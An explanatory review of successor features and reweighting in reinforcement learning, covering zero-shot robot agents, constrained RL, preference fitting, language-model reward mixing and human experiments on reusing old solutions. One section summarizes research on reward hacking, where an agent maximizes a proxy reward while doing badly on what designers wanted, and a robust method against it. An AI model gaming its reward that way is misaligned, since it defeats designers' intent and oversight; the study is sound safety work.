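The new method explores by aiming for states that the robot has rarely reached. In 17 test tasks, the robot had to move at a given speed and in a given direction. All the methods managed moderate speeds, but the earlier ones did much worse at high speeds because their data contained few fast movements. The new method still performed well at high speeds and had the best average. It also did better than the others when the robot had to tilt its body sharply, but worse at small tilts, possibly because it had used more of its limited capacity on extreme positions.

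The researchers compared the zero-shot agents with Fast-TD3, an agent trained separately on the reward for each task, which they treat as an approximate upper limit. This is more informative than comparing zero-shot methods only with each other, because it shows that a specialist can learn the high-speed tasks on which some agents fell behind.

They then ran the trained policies on a real Go2 without further training. An operator used a joystick to set the robot's speed, tilt and height, and the system turned these commands into a reward. The robot adopted new priorities immediately. It walked forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees, and it turned while keeping its body 0.32 metres above the ground. The researchers describe the movements as stable and natural.

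The demonstration covers only the kinds of commands that the designers prepared for. They directed exploration towards different speeds and tilts, not towards every possible state of the robot. The paper warns that the policies will struggle with tasks that need behaviour far outside the collected data. An operator can therefore choose freely among objectives about speed and posture, but has little reason to expect the robot to follow, for example, an instruction to push open a door.

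### Features that collapse

An agent that learns its own features can fail even when its training error is zero. Suppose that the network gives every state the same features, φ = c. With γ = 0.9, it can then satisfy the recursion for successor features exactly by setting ψ = 10c everywhere, because

c + 0.9 × 10c = 10c

The agent's predictions are perfect, but its features are the same in every state, so no choice of weights can give one action a higher estimated value than another. FB's training loss includes a penalty on B partly to prevent this.

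*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua et al., 2024) studies this problem, known as *representation collapse*. Earlier remedies added extra training objectives or a separate phase for learning features. Chua and colleagues instead train the product ψ·w to match the usual Q-learning target, which includes the reward the agent received. If some states give a reward and others don't, a network that represents them all identically can no longer reach zero error.

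This works because the agent has a real reward to learn from. Zero-shot agents train without one, so they still need a penalty or some other safeguard. The reward can also narrow what the agent learns. If an agent sees only parcel rewards, this training target doesn't train it to tell letters apart from empty rooms, so its features may not be able to express a later objective that involves letters.

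### When the environment changes too

Reweighting assumes a fixed environment. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, tested agents in environments that changed gradually. In one, an agent navigated four rooms using camera images. The floor became more and less slippery over time, so a random action sometimes replaced the one the agent chose. In the other tests, they changed the mass of a simulated body, such as a humanoid, every ten episodes.

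A neural network can fail in such a setting because new learning overwrites old knowledge (*interference*), and it can also gradually become worse at learning anything new (*loss of plasticity*). Chua and colleagues compared remedies for both. Resetting part of a network is meant to restore its ability to learn. Consolidation protects what the network already knows, for example by keeping slowly changing copies that pull it back towards its earlier state.

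Consolidation performed better than resets in both settings, and Chua and colleagues conclude that interference was the main problem. Their evidence is indirect because they didn't measure plasticity. A reset also erases useful knowledge, so it could lower performance even in a network that had become worse at learning.

Consolidating successor features worked better than consolidating Q-values when the changes were large, even when the Q-networks had more parameters than the successor-feature agent. When the mass varied by only a quarter of the largest amount the simulator could handle, consolidating Q-values worked best. The agents that had to walk or run kept the same objective throughout, so their results aren't evidence that reweighting helps when the environment changes. The results do suggest that predictions of features are easier to preserve than a single score.

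Zero-shot agents have trouble when their training data come from several environments. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in a 9 × 9 grid in which each cell had its own reward. The agents adapted to new rewards within six episodes when the arrangement of cells was fixed, but failed when the training data included several arrangements. The task vector z describes the reward but not the arrangement, so the agents learned a compromise that suited none of the arrangements.

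The effect was milder for a simulated humanoid that had to imitate recorded movements under different winds and strengths of gravity. Grigsby and colleagues measured how far its joints were from the correct positions:

| Training | Error in familiar conditions | Error in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One set of conditions | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Many conditions | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Many conditions, with a network that estimates the present ones | 121.5 | 145.9 |

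Training on many conditions made the robot 13 percent less accurate in familiar ones but much more accurate in unfamiliar ones. The added network, which estimates the conditions from the robot's recent movements, recovered nearly three quarters of the lost accuracy. This means the delivery robot, if trained in all of a city's weather, would need a way to detect the weather as well as a way to receive new priorities.

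### Rewards that people can't write down

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had a formula for the new reward that they could apply to any recorded step. Zero-shot methods depend on this. To find z for the humanoid, Asadulaev and colleagues used about 500,000 recorded steps, which a computer can score in moments. A person who took five seconds to judge each step would need almost 700 hours.

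In principle, an agent needs far fewer judgements. If the reward is exactly a weighted sum of 50 features, 50 well-chosen scores are enough to find all the weights. But real judgements are noisy, and somebody has to choose which steps to show. Many things people want from a robot, such as carrying a parcel gently or not startling pedestrians, are easier to recognize than to define.

Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, studied agents that can discover a reward only by acting and receiving feedback, as with direct human feedback or electricity prices. Such agents usually explore with a general-purpose policy until they have seen enough rewards. Bagot and colleagues instead use the trained model itself to explore. At each step, the agent estimates the weights from the rewards so far. It then picks the task vector with the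 highest sum of the return it expects under those weights and a bonus for visiting features whose weights are still uncertain.

Suppose the delivery robot has received many reactions to its speed but few to its noise level. The bonus then favours policies that vary the noise, because the robot will learn more from them. The bonus shrinks as the uncertainty does, and the robot increasingly does what it estimates people want.

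Bagot and colleagues tested the idea in a 9 × 9 grid, where the agent balanced exploring against collecting rewards. Searching for the best task vector by gradient descent gave unstable results, so they drew several vectors at random and used the most promising one. They present the work as a proof of concept. Their method assumes that feedback is a weighted sum of the model's features plus random noise, but people's reactions may not follow that pattern. If the features leave out something people care about, the method can't learn it from more feedback.

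Grigsby and colleagues tried another way to reduce the feedback an agent needs, training it on both a set of known rewards and the made-up rewards that zero-shot methods use. On objectives similar to the known rewards, the agent could match one trained only on those rewards, and it could also pursue other objectives. The designer still has to write down the known rewards, but those rewards no longer have to cover everything people might later ask for.

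## Changing an agent's priorities after training: what reweighting does and where it fails

Suppose the delivery robot has been at work for a year when its operator decides that saving energy should count for more. If the robot has stored successor features for several policies, the operator can change its priorities in four steps:

1. Write down the new weights, or let the robot estimate them from people's reactions.
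2. Multiply the stored ψ of each policy by the new w.
3. Read the totals that ψ predicts for each policy, and revise w if the winning policy looks wrong.
4. Let the robot act by GPI, and compare what it does with the forecast.

Reweighting leaves the robot's networks unchanged. *Visual Semantic Planning using Deep Successor Representations* (2017) froze every parameter except the reward weights w when the task changed but the scene did not, and the agent needed far fewer samples than a new network would have. If the operator can't state w, a regression can recover it after only a few steps under the new reward, according to *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021).

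### What the change costs

The usual alternative to reweighting is to train again. *From Reward-Free Pretraining to Pareto Fronts* (Azmani, Nowé and Rădulescu, 2026) objects that objectives rarely stay fixed. People change the weights after seeing the available trade-offs, and sometimes drop or add an objective. A method that trains one policy per weighting may then have to repeat its training runs dozens or hundreds of times.

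Another option is a single policy that takes the weights as an input. It trains on many sampled weightings, and the operator then enters the one they want. Chen and colleagues describe this as the more scalable approach, and it needs the least computation in use because the robot runs one network once per action. However, the network has to extrapolate to weightings it was not trained on. Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) point out in *TORA* that such policies can overfit to their training weights, and that a new objective requires retraining the whole policy.

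Azmani and colleagues tried a third approach, using a forward-backward agent trained once without rewards. They collected candidate task vectors z by applying B to states the agent had visited. They then ran the policy for each candidate and measured its total for each objective, instead of predicting the totals with ψ. For any weighting, they picked the candidate with the highest weighted total. The totals don't depend on the weights, so the same runs can serve every weighting. With 100 candidates and ten runs each, an operator would need 1,000 runs, after which changing the weights would take only arithmetic.

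One trained agent recovered good trade-offs in Deep Sea Treasure and Fruit Tree Navigation, two benchmarks with known best trade-offs, including after a change in which objectives counted. Both are small environments, and a physical robot can't always do a thousand trial runs.

| Approach | Work before use | Work for new weights | Forecast for each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | One training run | Another training run | No |
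| Policy with weights as input | Training on many weightings | Enter the weights | Not if the network outputs only actions |
| Successor features with GPI | Several policies, with ψ for each | Multiply every ψ by w at each choice | Yes, predicted |
| Forward-backward with test runs | One reward-free training run, then test runs | Pick the best measured candidate | Yes, measured |

### Reading the forecast

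The last column helps anyone who has to approve a change before the robot carries it out. An ordinary Q-value of 7 for the back lane could come from many combinations of speed and energy use. The successor features (8, −2) show that the robot should earn 8 points for speed and use 2 units of energy, and that the energy penalty took one point off the score. An operator who had expected to give up less speed can see this and adjust w without sending the robot out.

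Each forecast is for one stored policy, but GPI may not follow any of them. Suppose the robot was trained with 1 point added for each parcel and 2 points subtracted for each collision. One road leads from the depot to a junction. Beyond it, the main road yields 6 parcels and no collisions, and a crowded side street yields 9 parcels and 2 collisions. Under the old weights the routes scored 6 and 5, so the stored policy takes the main road, and its forecast at the depot is 6 parcels and no collisions.

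Now the operator lowers the collision penalty to 1 point. The forecast at the depot is still 6 parcels and no collisions, because the stored policy hasn't changed. But at the junction the new scores are 6 and 7, so the robot turns into the side street. Its final score is higher than forecast, consistent with the GPI theorem, but it has two collisions that the depot forecast didn't include. The theorem's guarantee covers only the weighted sum, not the individual objectives. An operator who cares about a particular objective should therefore evaluate the GPI policy itself, by learning its own ψ or by running it in simulation, before relying on the forecast.

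### Objectives the features leave out

No weighting can express an objective that the features leave out, as the hospital request showed. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) describes this as a limit on the method's practical use.

If the robot estimates its weights from reactions, it can also draw the wrong lesson. Say its only feature is speed, and it has two experiences to learn from. It drove through the suburbs at speed 1 and nobody minded, a reaction of 0. It drove past the hospital at speed 3 and residents complained, a reaction of −3. The weight that fits both best is

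w = (1 × 0 + 3 × (−3)) / (1² + 3²) = −0.9

so the robot concludes that people dislike speed. It slows down everywhere and keeps driving past the hospital.

An operator who monitors the errors in the fit can tell that something is missing from the list, though not what. With w = −0.9, the robot predicts −0.9 for the suburbs, where the reaction was 0, so the error is 0.9. If it later passes the hospital slowly and still gets a −3, the error is 2.1.

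Adding the missing feature takes less work than training from scratch. The existing entries of ψ stay valid, and each stored policy needs only one new entry, which the robot can learn from old recordings if its distance from the hospital can be worked out from them. But none of the old policies was trained to avoid the hospital, so GPI may have few useful policies to choose from until the robot learns one that avoids it.

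### Limits that are not weights

Some instructions don't have the form of a trade-off. "Never have more than one collision on a trip" is an example. Imagine two routes that both deliver 10 parcels. On one, the robot scrapes a bollard exactly once every trip. On the other, it has no collisions on nine trips out of ten, and ten collisions on the tenth. The average is one collision per trip in both cases, so the two routes have the same ψ and the same score under every possible w. Only the first obeys the rule. (Even for rules about averages, no penalty will select a compromise that lies on a concave part of the Pareto front.)

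*Constrained reinforcement learning* deals with limits directly. Besides rewards, the environment returns costs, and the agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, built a method of this kind called SafeDSR. It learns one ψ and two sets of weights, one that turns ψ into expected reward and one that turns it into expected cost. The agent takes the action with the highest

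expected reward − λ × expected cost

where λ is a penalty that the agent adjusts by itself. After each trip,

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.001 × (cost of the trip − budget))

With a budget of 5, a trip with a cost of 15 raises λ by 0.01. Each step in the test environment also has a time penalty of 0.01, so after one such trip, a step through a forbidden area is already penalized twice as much as an ordinary step.

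Comparing SafeDSR with SafeDQN isolates the role of successor features. SafeDQN adjusts the penalty weight λ by the same rule but combines reward and penalty into a single Q-value, so all its estimates become outdated whenever λ changes. SafeDSR only has to update λ in its formula.

Girstl and colleagues ran both, along with standard constrained methods, in a simulated maze of one, two or three rooms. The agent had to reach a goal, and each step inside a marked area added 1 to its cost. The table gives how many trips reached the goal within budget during 500,000 training steps, averaged over the middle half of ten runs.

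| Method | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDSR | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 |
| SafeDQN | 8,164 | 98 | 0.2 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | 3,467 | 9 | 0 |

SafeDSR did worse than SafeDQN and TRPO-PID in one room, and much better than every other method in the larger mazes. Part of the gap probably comes from tuning and exploration rather than successor features. Girstl and colleagues tuned their own method but ran the standard ones with default settings, and they suspect that those methods explored too little to find a way round the marked area. SafeDQN is the fairer comparison because it explored exactly as SafeDSR did, and with more training steps it did much better in two rooms.

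The results also show that limiting the average cost does not keep every trip within budget. In three rooms, SafeDSR reached the goal 1,324 times during training and stayed within budget on about half of those trips. At the end of training, its typical cost there was 5.8, slightly over the limit. Because λ starts at zero and rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, the agent has to break the limit to learn it, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so on a pavement.

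The experiment that changed the forbidden area is more relevant to an operator. An agent trained with a diamond-shaped area was tested with either a square one or an inverted diamond, which swapped nearly all the permitted and forbidden ground. With only the reward and cost weights refitted, the agent went around the square and found a way through the inverted diamond, although its stored predictions came from a policy that had learned to avoid most of the ground now permitted. Girstl and colleagues show this mainly by plotting the agent's paths, because success rates aren't comparable between areas of different difficulty.

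They also found that the features needed to include some information about places the agent had been avoiding. Agents generally adapted better if their feature network was first trained on random positions from all over the maze. Without that, further training of the whole model sometimes made performance worse.

SafeDSR lets the operator set a budget instead of hand-picking a penalty, and change the budgeted quantity after training. It doesn't guarantee that each trip stays within the budget.

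### Weights from a few judgements

Many operators can say which of two trips they prefer but not how many parcels a unit of energy is worth. Let e be that worth, in parcels. Each preference narrows the range of possible values for e. If the operator prefers 10 parcels for 8 units of energy over 8 parcels for 2 units, then 10 − 8e is more than 8 − 2e, so e is below 1/3. If they also prefer 9 parcels for 3 units over 10 parcels for 8, then e is above 0.2.

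That may or may not be precise enough. Suppose the robot now has to choose between a long trip with 20 parcels for 40 units and a shorter one with 12 parcels for 8 units. They tie at e = 0.25, in the middle of the range, so the two judgements don't settle it:

| Trip | Score if e = 0.2 | Score if e = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long (20 parcels, 40 units) | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| Short (12 parcels, 8 units) | 10.4 | 9.3 |

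A program that picked one value, say 0.22, would send the robot on the long trip without showing that the decision was close. Since re-scoring takes very little compute, the robot can instead score its policies at several weightings that fit the judgements. If the same policy wins each time, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. If not, it is most useful to ask the operator which of the two trips they prefer.

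Liu, Kong and Zhang, in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration*, take advantage of having only a few weights to learn. They had a language model write several readable partial rewards for a robot arm and fitted the weights between them to human preferences. They then updated the arm's policy, steering each update along the Pareto front so that the arm wouldn't get worse on other objectives. In simulation, the arm learned to unlock a door and open a window about as reliably as with an expert's reward, and to open a cabinet better than with the expert's reward. They didn't report how many human judgements the method needs, which an operator would most want to know. They also retrain the policy after each change of weights, while an agent with successor features would re-score the policies it already has.

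### Choosing for the worst plausible weights

When the robot can't ask more questions, it can guard against being wrong by choosing the option with the better worst case. In the example above, that is the short trip, which is never worth less than 9.3, while the long one can fall to 6.7. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds this kind of caution into training.

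Their concern is *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the reward it was given and badly on what its designers wanted. They start from a trusted reference policy and assume that, over the situations this policy meets, the stated reward (the *proxy*) and the true one have a correlation of r. Elsewhere the two may differ in any way. The agent then maximizes its return under the worst reward that fits this description. That comes to maximizing a guaranteed improvement over the reference policy:

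true improvement ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, and χ² measures how much the new policy's distribution of visits over states and actions differs from the reference policy's. With r = 0.8, P = 2 and χ² = 13, the guarantee is 1.6 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2, so the new policy might be worse than the reference policy. If the agent gets the same proxy gain while staying closer to the reference policy, with χ² = 8, the guarantee rises to 1.6 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4.

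A second version assumes, as successor features do, that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The worst case is then the worst set of weights, which is less extreme than the worst of all possible reward functions, and a person can read those weights.

Liu and colleagues compared both with ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. Two of the tests simulated road traffic and pandemic policy. In each, they measured the return under the worst weights twice, once using only the proxy's features and once using the true reward's features, some of which the agent had never seen. The reference policy scores zero.

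| Method | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Worst reward of any shape | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Worst feature weights | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

The version with feature weights was the only one to beat the reference policy in its own worst case, and only when its list of features was complete. The true traffic reward depends on commuting time, but the proxy uses vehicle speed instead. Under the true features, this version did worse than the more general one. In the pandemic test it kept its lead but dropped from above the reference policy to below it. The hospital problem therefore remains, because caution about the weights doesn't help with an objective that has no weight.

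The method also did well where reward hacking was a real danger. Under the true pandemic reward, the version with feature weights scored 3.65, while ORPO scored −1.04, worse than the reference policy. But caution can also lower the score. Under the true traffic reward, the general version scored 12.7, compared with 16.9 for ORPO.

The worst-case weights can help diagnose what a proxy is missing. In the pandemic test, with the true features included, the weight on a "political" term that the designers had forgotten to put in the proxy was 0.97. This works only if the list of features used for the check contains the missing term.

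These agents learn new policies and store no ψ, so training them is a way to prepare for uncertain weights before deployment. An operator could train one cautious policy this way and keep it alongside the others.

### Small errors under large weights

An operator who worries about collisions may be tempted to give them an enormous penalty. This can backfire. Suppose the robot's estimates are slightly wrong for one of two routes:

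| Route | Parcels | True collisions per trip | Estimated collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| High street | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Market lane | 8 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

With a penalty of 1 per collision, the robot takes the high street, which is better on both counts. With a penalty of 1,000, the estimated scores are 0 for the high street and 3 for the market lane, so the robot switches to the market lane and has twice as many collisions. The true scores are 0 and −12. An error of only 0.015 collisions per trip in the market lane's estimate causes the switch, which happens at any penalty above 400.

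Only the ratio of the weights matters here, so scaling them all down doesn't help. A large penalty makes the choice depend almost entirely on one entry of ψ, and for rare events that entry tends to be the least reliable. If the robot estimated the two collision rates by counting collisions on 200 trips along each route, it would rank them in the wrong order about one time in seven.

The remedy is to gather better data on the rare feature before raising its weight. SafeDSR does some of this during training by favouring unusual rewards and costs in a fifth of the samples it draws for its feature network. An operator can also check how small a change would make the agent choose differently. If a route wins only because its estimated collision rate is a few thousandths lower, they should test it before using it.

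### Priorities far from anything trained

A small change in weights usually changes the best policy only slightly, and the guarantee for generalized policy improvement (GPI) weakens as the new weights get farther from the nearest trained weights. How well reweighting works depends on what the robot never had a reason to learn.

The ring road earns 10 points for speed and uses 8 units of energy, while the back lane earns 8 points and uses 2 units. A canal path earns 5 points and uses half a unit, but no stored policy uses it, and its entrance is two turns away from any route those policies take.

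| Energy weight | Ring road | Back lane | Canal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 4.75 |
| 3.5 | −18 | 1 | 3.25 |

At 0.5, not knowing about the canal doesn't lower the robot's score. Above 2, the canal is the best route, but GPI misses it for the same reason it missed room C. The robot takes the lane instead and scores 1 when it could have scored 3.25. This is still far better than staying on the ring road, but the robot can't tell from its scores that a better route exists.

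In such a case, reweighting makes sense as a stopgap. The robot follows its GPI policy, which needs no extra training, while a copy trains in simulation under the new weights and adds its policy to the list.

New reward weights also can't correct for a change in the town itself. To handle such changes, Nikulski and colleagues give the agent a second set of weights that describes the environment's dynamics, such as how slippery the ground is. The score is then the product of the dynamics weights, a learned table of predictions, and the reward weights. When the agent uses predictions it learned under other dynamics, the result is exact only for the first step. The 93.6 percent accuracy in their grid came from training with both rewards and dynamics varying. Agents trained with only the rewards varying reached 86.8 percent, and agents trained with only the dynamics varying reached 91.3 percent.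 The dynamics weights don't help an operator who has the wrong reward weights.

### Language models and other generators

Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. They usually combine several reward models, for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, into one weighted sum and tune the model on it. But users have different priorities, and developers don't want to retune a large model for each user. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) formally defines the goal as a model π(y | x, w), whose response y depends on both the prompt x and the weights w, with no retraining when w changes.

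One family of methods mixes the outputs of several specialists. TORA is a clear example, although it controls simulated robots and isn't a language model. It uses *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plan of future positions remains. Li and colleagues first train one such model on recorded behaviour. They then tune a separate copy for each objective, using pairs of recorded movements in which one is, for instance, faster than the other. When the user gives weights, TORA adds up the corrections that the specialists suggest at each step:

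combined correction = w₁ × (speed model's correction) + w₂ × (energy model's correction)

A new objective needs one new specialist, and the others stay the same.

The experiments tested 501 weightings on each of four simulated bodies and measured *hypervolume*, the size of the region of trade-offs that a set of policies covers. Among methods that don't see preference weights in training, TORA scored highest on three bodies and was just behind on the fourth (3.17 against 3.19). It came close to a diffusion method that does see the weights, though it covered slightly less for the four-legged ant.

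TORA has also been tested on safety. On six navigation tasks, researchers tried a range of weights and kept the one with the highest reward whose cost was under the limit. TORA stayed under the limit on all six. So did a competing method that trains on reward and cost signals, and it collected nearly four times the reward on one task, flying a drone in a circle (0.60 against 0.16). TORA has trouble with very random environments and with discrete actions.

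TORA doesn't learn successor features. It estimates only the direction in which each specialist would push a plan, not how fast the plan will be or how much energy it will use. The user can therefore change the mixture of specialists but can't predict its effects from these estimates.

Similar methods for language models mix the specialists' probabilities for the next word. Here the difference from re-scoring also affects which words are chosen. In the ideal case, a specialist's probabilities reflect the best total it could still reach if it wrote the rest alone. Mixing two specialists then amounts to adding two totals that a single continuation may not be able to achieve together.

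In the building with three rooms, a parcel specialist could collect 10 parcels after the left door, 9 after the middle and 2 after the right. A letter specialist could collect 8, 13 and 14 letters after the same doors. The sums are 18, 22 and 16, so the mixture goes through the middle door. This happens to be the right choice, because room C offers 8 parcels and 12 letters. If somebody removes that option and leaves only a choice between 9 parcels and 13 letters, the sums don't change. The mixture still goes through the middle door and collects at most 13 items, although it could collect 16 through the left door.

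Successor features avoid this mistake because both totals in ψ come from the same policy. With the parcel and letter policies stored, GPI sends the agent left in both buildings, which is right in the altered building but wrong in the original. Mixing specialists overestimates the value of compromises, while re-scoring old policies underestimates it. TORA should overestimate compromises less than a word-by-word mixture does, since its specialists all judge the same complete plan.

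Other methods are closer to re-scoring. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), the language model proposes several continuations at natural breaks in its answer, and a *process reward model*, which scores unfinished answers for one objective such as accuracy or honesty, picks among them. This shifted the answers towards the chosen objective without further training of the language model. Such a score corresponds to an entry of ψ if it predicts, for example, how accurate the finished answer will be, but to a reward feature φ if it rates only the text so far. Only a predictive score can steer the model away from a sound first step that leads to a dead end.

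*Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) applies successor features directly to language. It treats the text so far as the state and the next word or word fragment as the action. Adding a given word to a text always produces the same result, so ψ depends only on the resulting text. Once the system has learned ψ, it can compute the value of each possible next word for any w, using the same procedure as the operator. TORA and the two decoding methods from 2025 don't do this.

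Such a ψ predicts how one particular language model would go on writing. Retuning the model would make these predictions out of date, and the system would have to learn them again. It would also need a way to measure each feature. A counter can measure parcels and a meter can measure energy, but honesty would require a reward model, and a large weight on honesty would multiply that model's errors.

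## Experiments with people: do humans reuse old solutions under new rewards?

A person whose priorities change faces much the same problem as the delivery robot. Somebody who knows where to get a cheap lunch may later want lunch, strong coffee and a quiet table. They can plan the trip from scratch or go back to a place that served them well before. Psychologists study this choice by letting people learn one set of rewards, then changing the rewards and recording people's next choices before they get any feedback. If people store successor features and choose by GPI, they should make the same mistakes as this method.

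### Changed payments and changed links

Earlier experiments on flexible choice mostly changed only the reward. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food and then eats its fill of that food. If it then presses less, it must be relying on more than a single stored value for pressing. Researchers took this as a sign of planning, but Carvalho and colleagues point out that a rat with a successor representation would also press less, because it stores its predictions of future states separately from the rewards.

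In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues separated the two explanations with two chains of pictures. Picture 1 led to picture 3 and then to picture 5, which paid $10. Picture 2 led to picture 4 and then to picture 6, which paid $1. People learned to prefer picture 1 as a starting point. The experimenters then changed the later part of the chains and showed people only that part. In some games the two payments changed places. In others the links changed, so that picture 3 led to picture 6 and picture 4 to picture 5. Picture 2 was now the better start in both cases, but nobody had seen it since the change. Without discounting, three kinds of learner would value pictures 1 and 2 as follows:

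| Learner | After the payments change | After the links change |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | $10 and $1 | $10 and $1 |
| Successor representation | $1 and $10 | $10 and $1 |
| Planner with a full model | $1 and $10 | $1 and $10 |

People shifted towards picture 2 both when the payments changed and when the links changed, but the shift was larger when the payments changed. Neither a successor representation nor a planner would produce that pattern alone, so Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people use a mixture of the two. People also took longer to answer after the links changed, which is consistent with planning more when their stored predictions were out of date.

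A planner who learned new rewards faster than new links could produce the same difference. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which people chose their own routes. In one condition, a large reward appeared in a place that people had learned to avoid. Only a reward had changed, so such a planner should have adjusted easily, but people did only about as well as they did after a change of links. A successor representation explains this because it predicts few visits to places the old policy avoided, just as the predicted number of visits from the depot to the warehouse was zero.

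These tests give only one answer per person for each change. In *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, Kahn and Daw (2025) used a game to measure the mixture over hundreds of choices. On each voyage, 100 people picked one of two islands and then one of its two boats, each with its own hidden chance of holding treasure. Between voyages, a randomly chosen boat came to the player and showed whether it held any. Players saw this without travelling to the boat's island, so they needed some model of the game to use the information when they next chose an island.

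A planner values an island by its better boat, while a successor representation averages the island's boats, weighted by how often the person has been choosing each one. Suppose the boats on one island give a reward 15 and 85 percent of the time, and the person picks the better one on four visits out of five. The planner's value is 0.85, and the successor representation's is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.71. If the two boats swap reward probabilities, the planner's value stays at 0.85, but the successor representation's falls to 0.29 until the person's choices change. The boats on the other island give a reward 32.5 and 67.5 percent of the time. If they swap too, that island scores about 0.40 with the same habits, so the successor representation leads to the wrong choice of island.

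Other changes reversed which island was better but left the better boat on each island the same, so the old predictions still pointed to the right island. After these changes, the successor representation had 60 percent of the weight in the model that best fitted people's choices, and planning had the rest. When the better boats had changed, the successor representation's share was 34 percent. Kahn and Daw conclude that people rely more on stored predictions when those predictions are reliable. The shift appeared in 93 of the 100 individual estimates, but the estimates aren't independent because the statistical model pulls each one towards the group average.

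### A new mixture of needs

In 2021 Momchil Tomov, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman tested reweighting in people. According to Carvalho and colleagues, participants saw the weights for each trial, then made two choices to reach an outcome with several features. The layout and features stayed the same while the weights changed. A participant might practise being hungry, with weights (1, 0, 0), and groggy, with weights (0, 1, 0), and then be tested once on being hungry, groggy and in search of fun, with weights (1, 1, 1).

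Made-up numbers show how such a test can separate the theories. Suppose there are three places, and each offers some food, coffee and fun:

| Place | Food, coffee, fun | Worth when hungry | Worth when groggy | Worth with all three needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner | (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Café | (0, 7, 6) | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Arcade | (4, 4, 7) | 4 | 4 | 15 |

A planner goes to the arcade. A person who reuses the better of their two trained solutions goes to the café. A model-free learner that ignores the weights and averages past rewards goes to the diner, whose average reward in training was 5, compared with 3.5 for the café and 4 for the arcade.

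People tended to choose the trained solution that did better under the new weights, even when it wasn't the best choice available. Neither planning nor model-free learning could explain this. However, each person had only one test trial, so the experiment measured the group's preference but not how consistently any one person reused solutions.

### Four cities and changing gem prices

In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) repeated the test trials many times while scanning 38 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). This method tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by several seconds. On each trial, people saw prices, some of them negative, for three kinds of gem. After a pause, four cities appeared in random order, and people had 1.5 seconds to choose one and collect its gems. Their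 profit was the price of each kind of gem times the number of those gems in the city, summed over the three kinds. This is φ·w, with gem counts as the features φ and prices as the weights w.

The gem counts were:

- City 1: (120, 50, 110)
- City 2: (90, 80, 190)
- City 3: (140, 150, 40)
- City 4: (60, 200, 20)

People learned these counts from a feedback screen, which showed the gems in the chosen city and the profit. Each block started with 32 training trials that used four sets of prices. City 1 was best for (1, −1, 0) and (1, −2, 0), and City 4 was best for (−1, 1, 0) and (−2, 1, 0). Cities 2 and 3 lost money or earned little.

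Participants then completed 20 test trials with new prices and no feedback, mixed with 16 more training trials. With prices of (−1, 1, 1), City 1 is worth −120 + 50 + 110 = 40, and the same calculation gives 180 for City 2, 50 for City 3 and 160 for City 4. A planner who knows all the counts chooses City 2. An agent that considers only its two trained solutions, Cities 1 and 4, chooses City 4.

All four sets of test prices separate the two strategies in this way:

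| Test prices | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 | Planner | Trained solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −1) | 80 | −90 | 90 | −100 | City 3 | City 1 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 40 | 180 | 50 | 160 | City 2 | City 4 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 180 | 200 | 30 | −120 | City 2 | City 1 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 60 | −20 | 250 | 240 | City 3 | City 4 |

People chose one of the two trained cities on 68.8 percent of test trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. When they did, they chose the better one 92.9 percent of the time. Their choice between the two depended on the new prices, so they weren't just repeating a habit.

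People lost few points by reusing solutions. Over the four sets of test prices, they earned 147 points per trial, compared with 180 for perfect planning, 165 for always taking the better of the trained cities, and 77 for random choice.

Choices differed between people and between prices, which the average does not show. About half the participants behaved as the reuse strategy predicts throughout the test, and the other half did so only partly. At prices (1, 1, −1), participants chose City 4, the better of the trained solutions, and City 3, the planner's choice, equally often.

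### What the brain images showed

Hall-McMaster and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize from brain activity which of four cities a person was looking at on the feedback screen, then applied it to test trials. Chance would give each city a probability of 25 percent. In the occipitotemporal cortex, a region at the back and sides of the brain that includes the visual areas, the classifier gave the better trained city an average probability of 28.1 percent. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which other research links to choosing actions by context, the average was 25.9 percent. Both differences from chance are small but statistically reliable. In both regions, the signal for the better trained city was also stronger than the signal for the city that would have earned the most.

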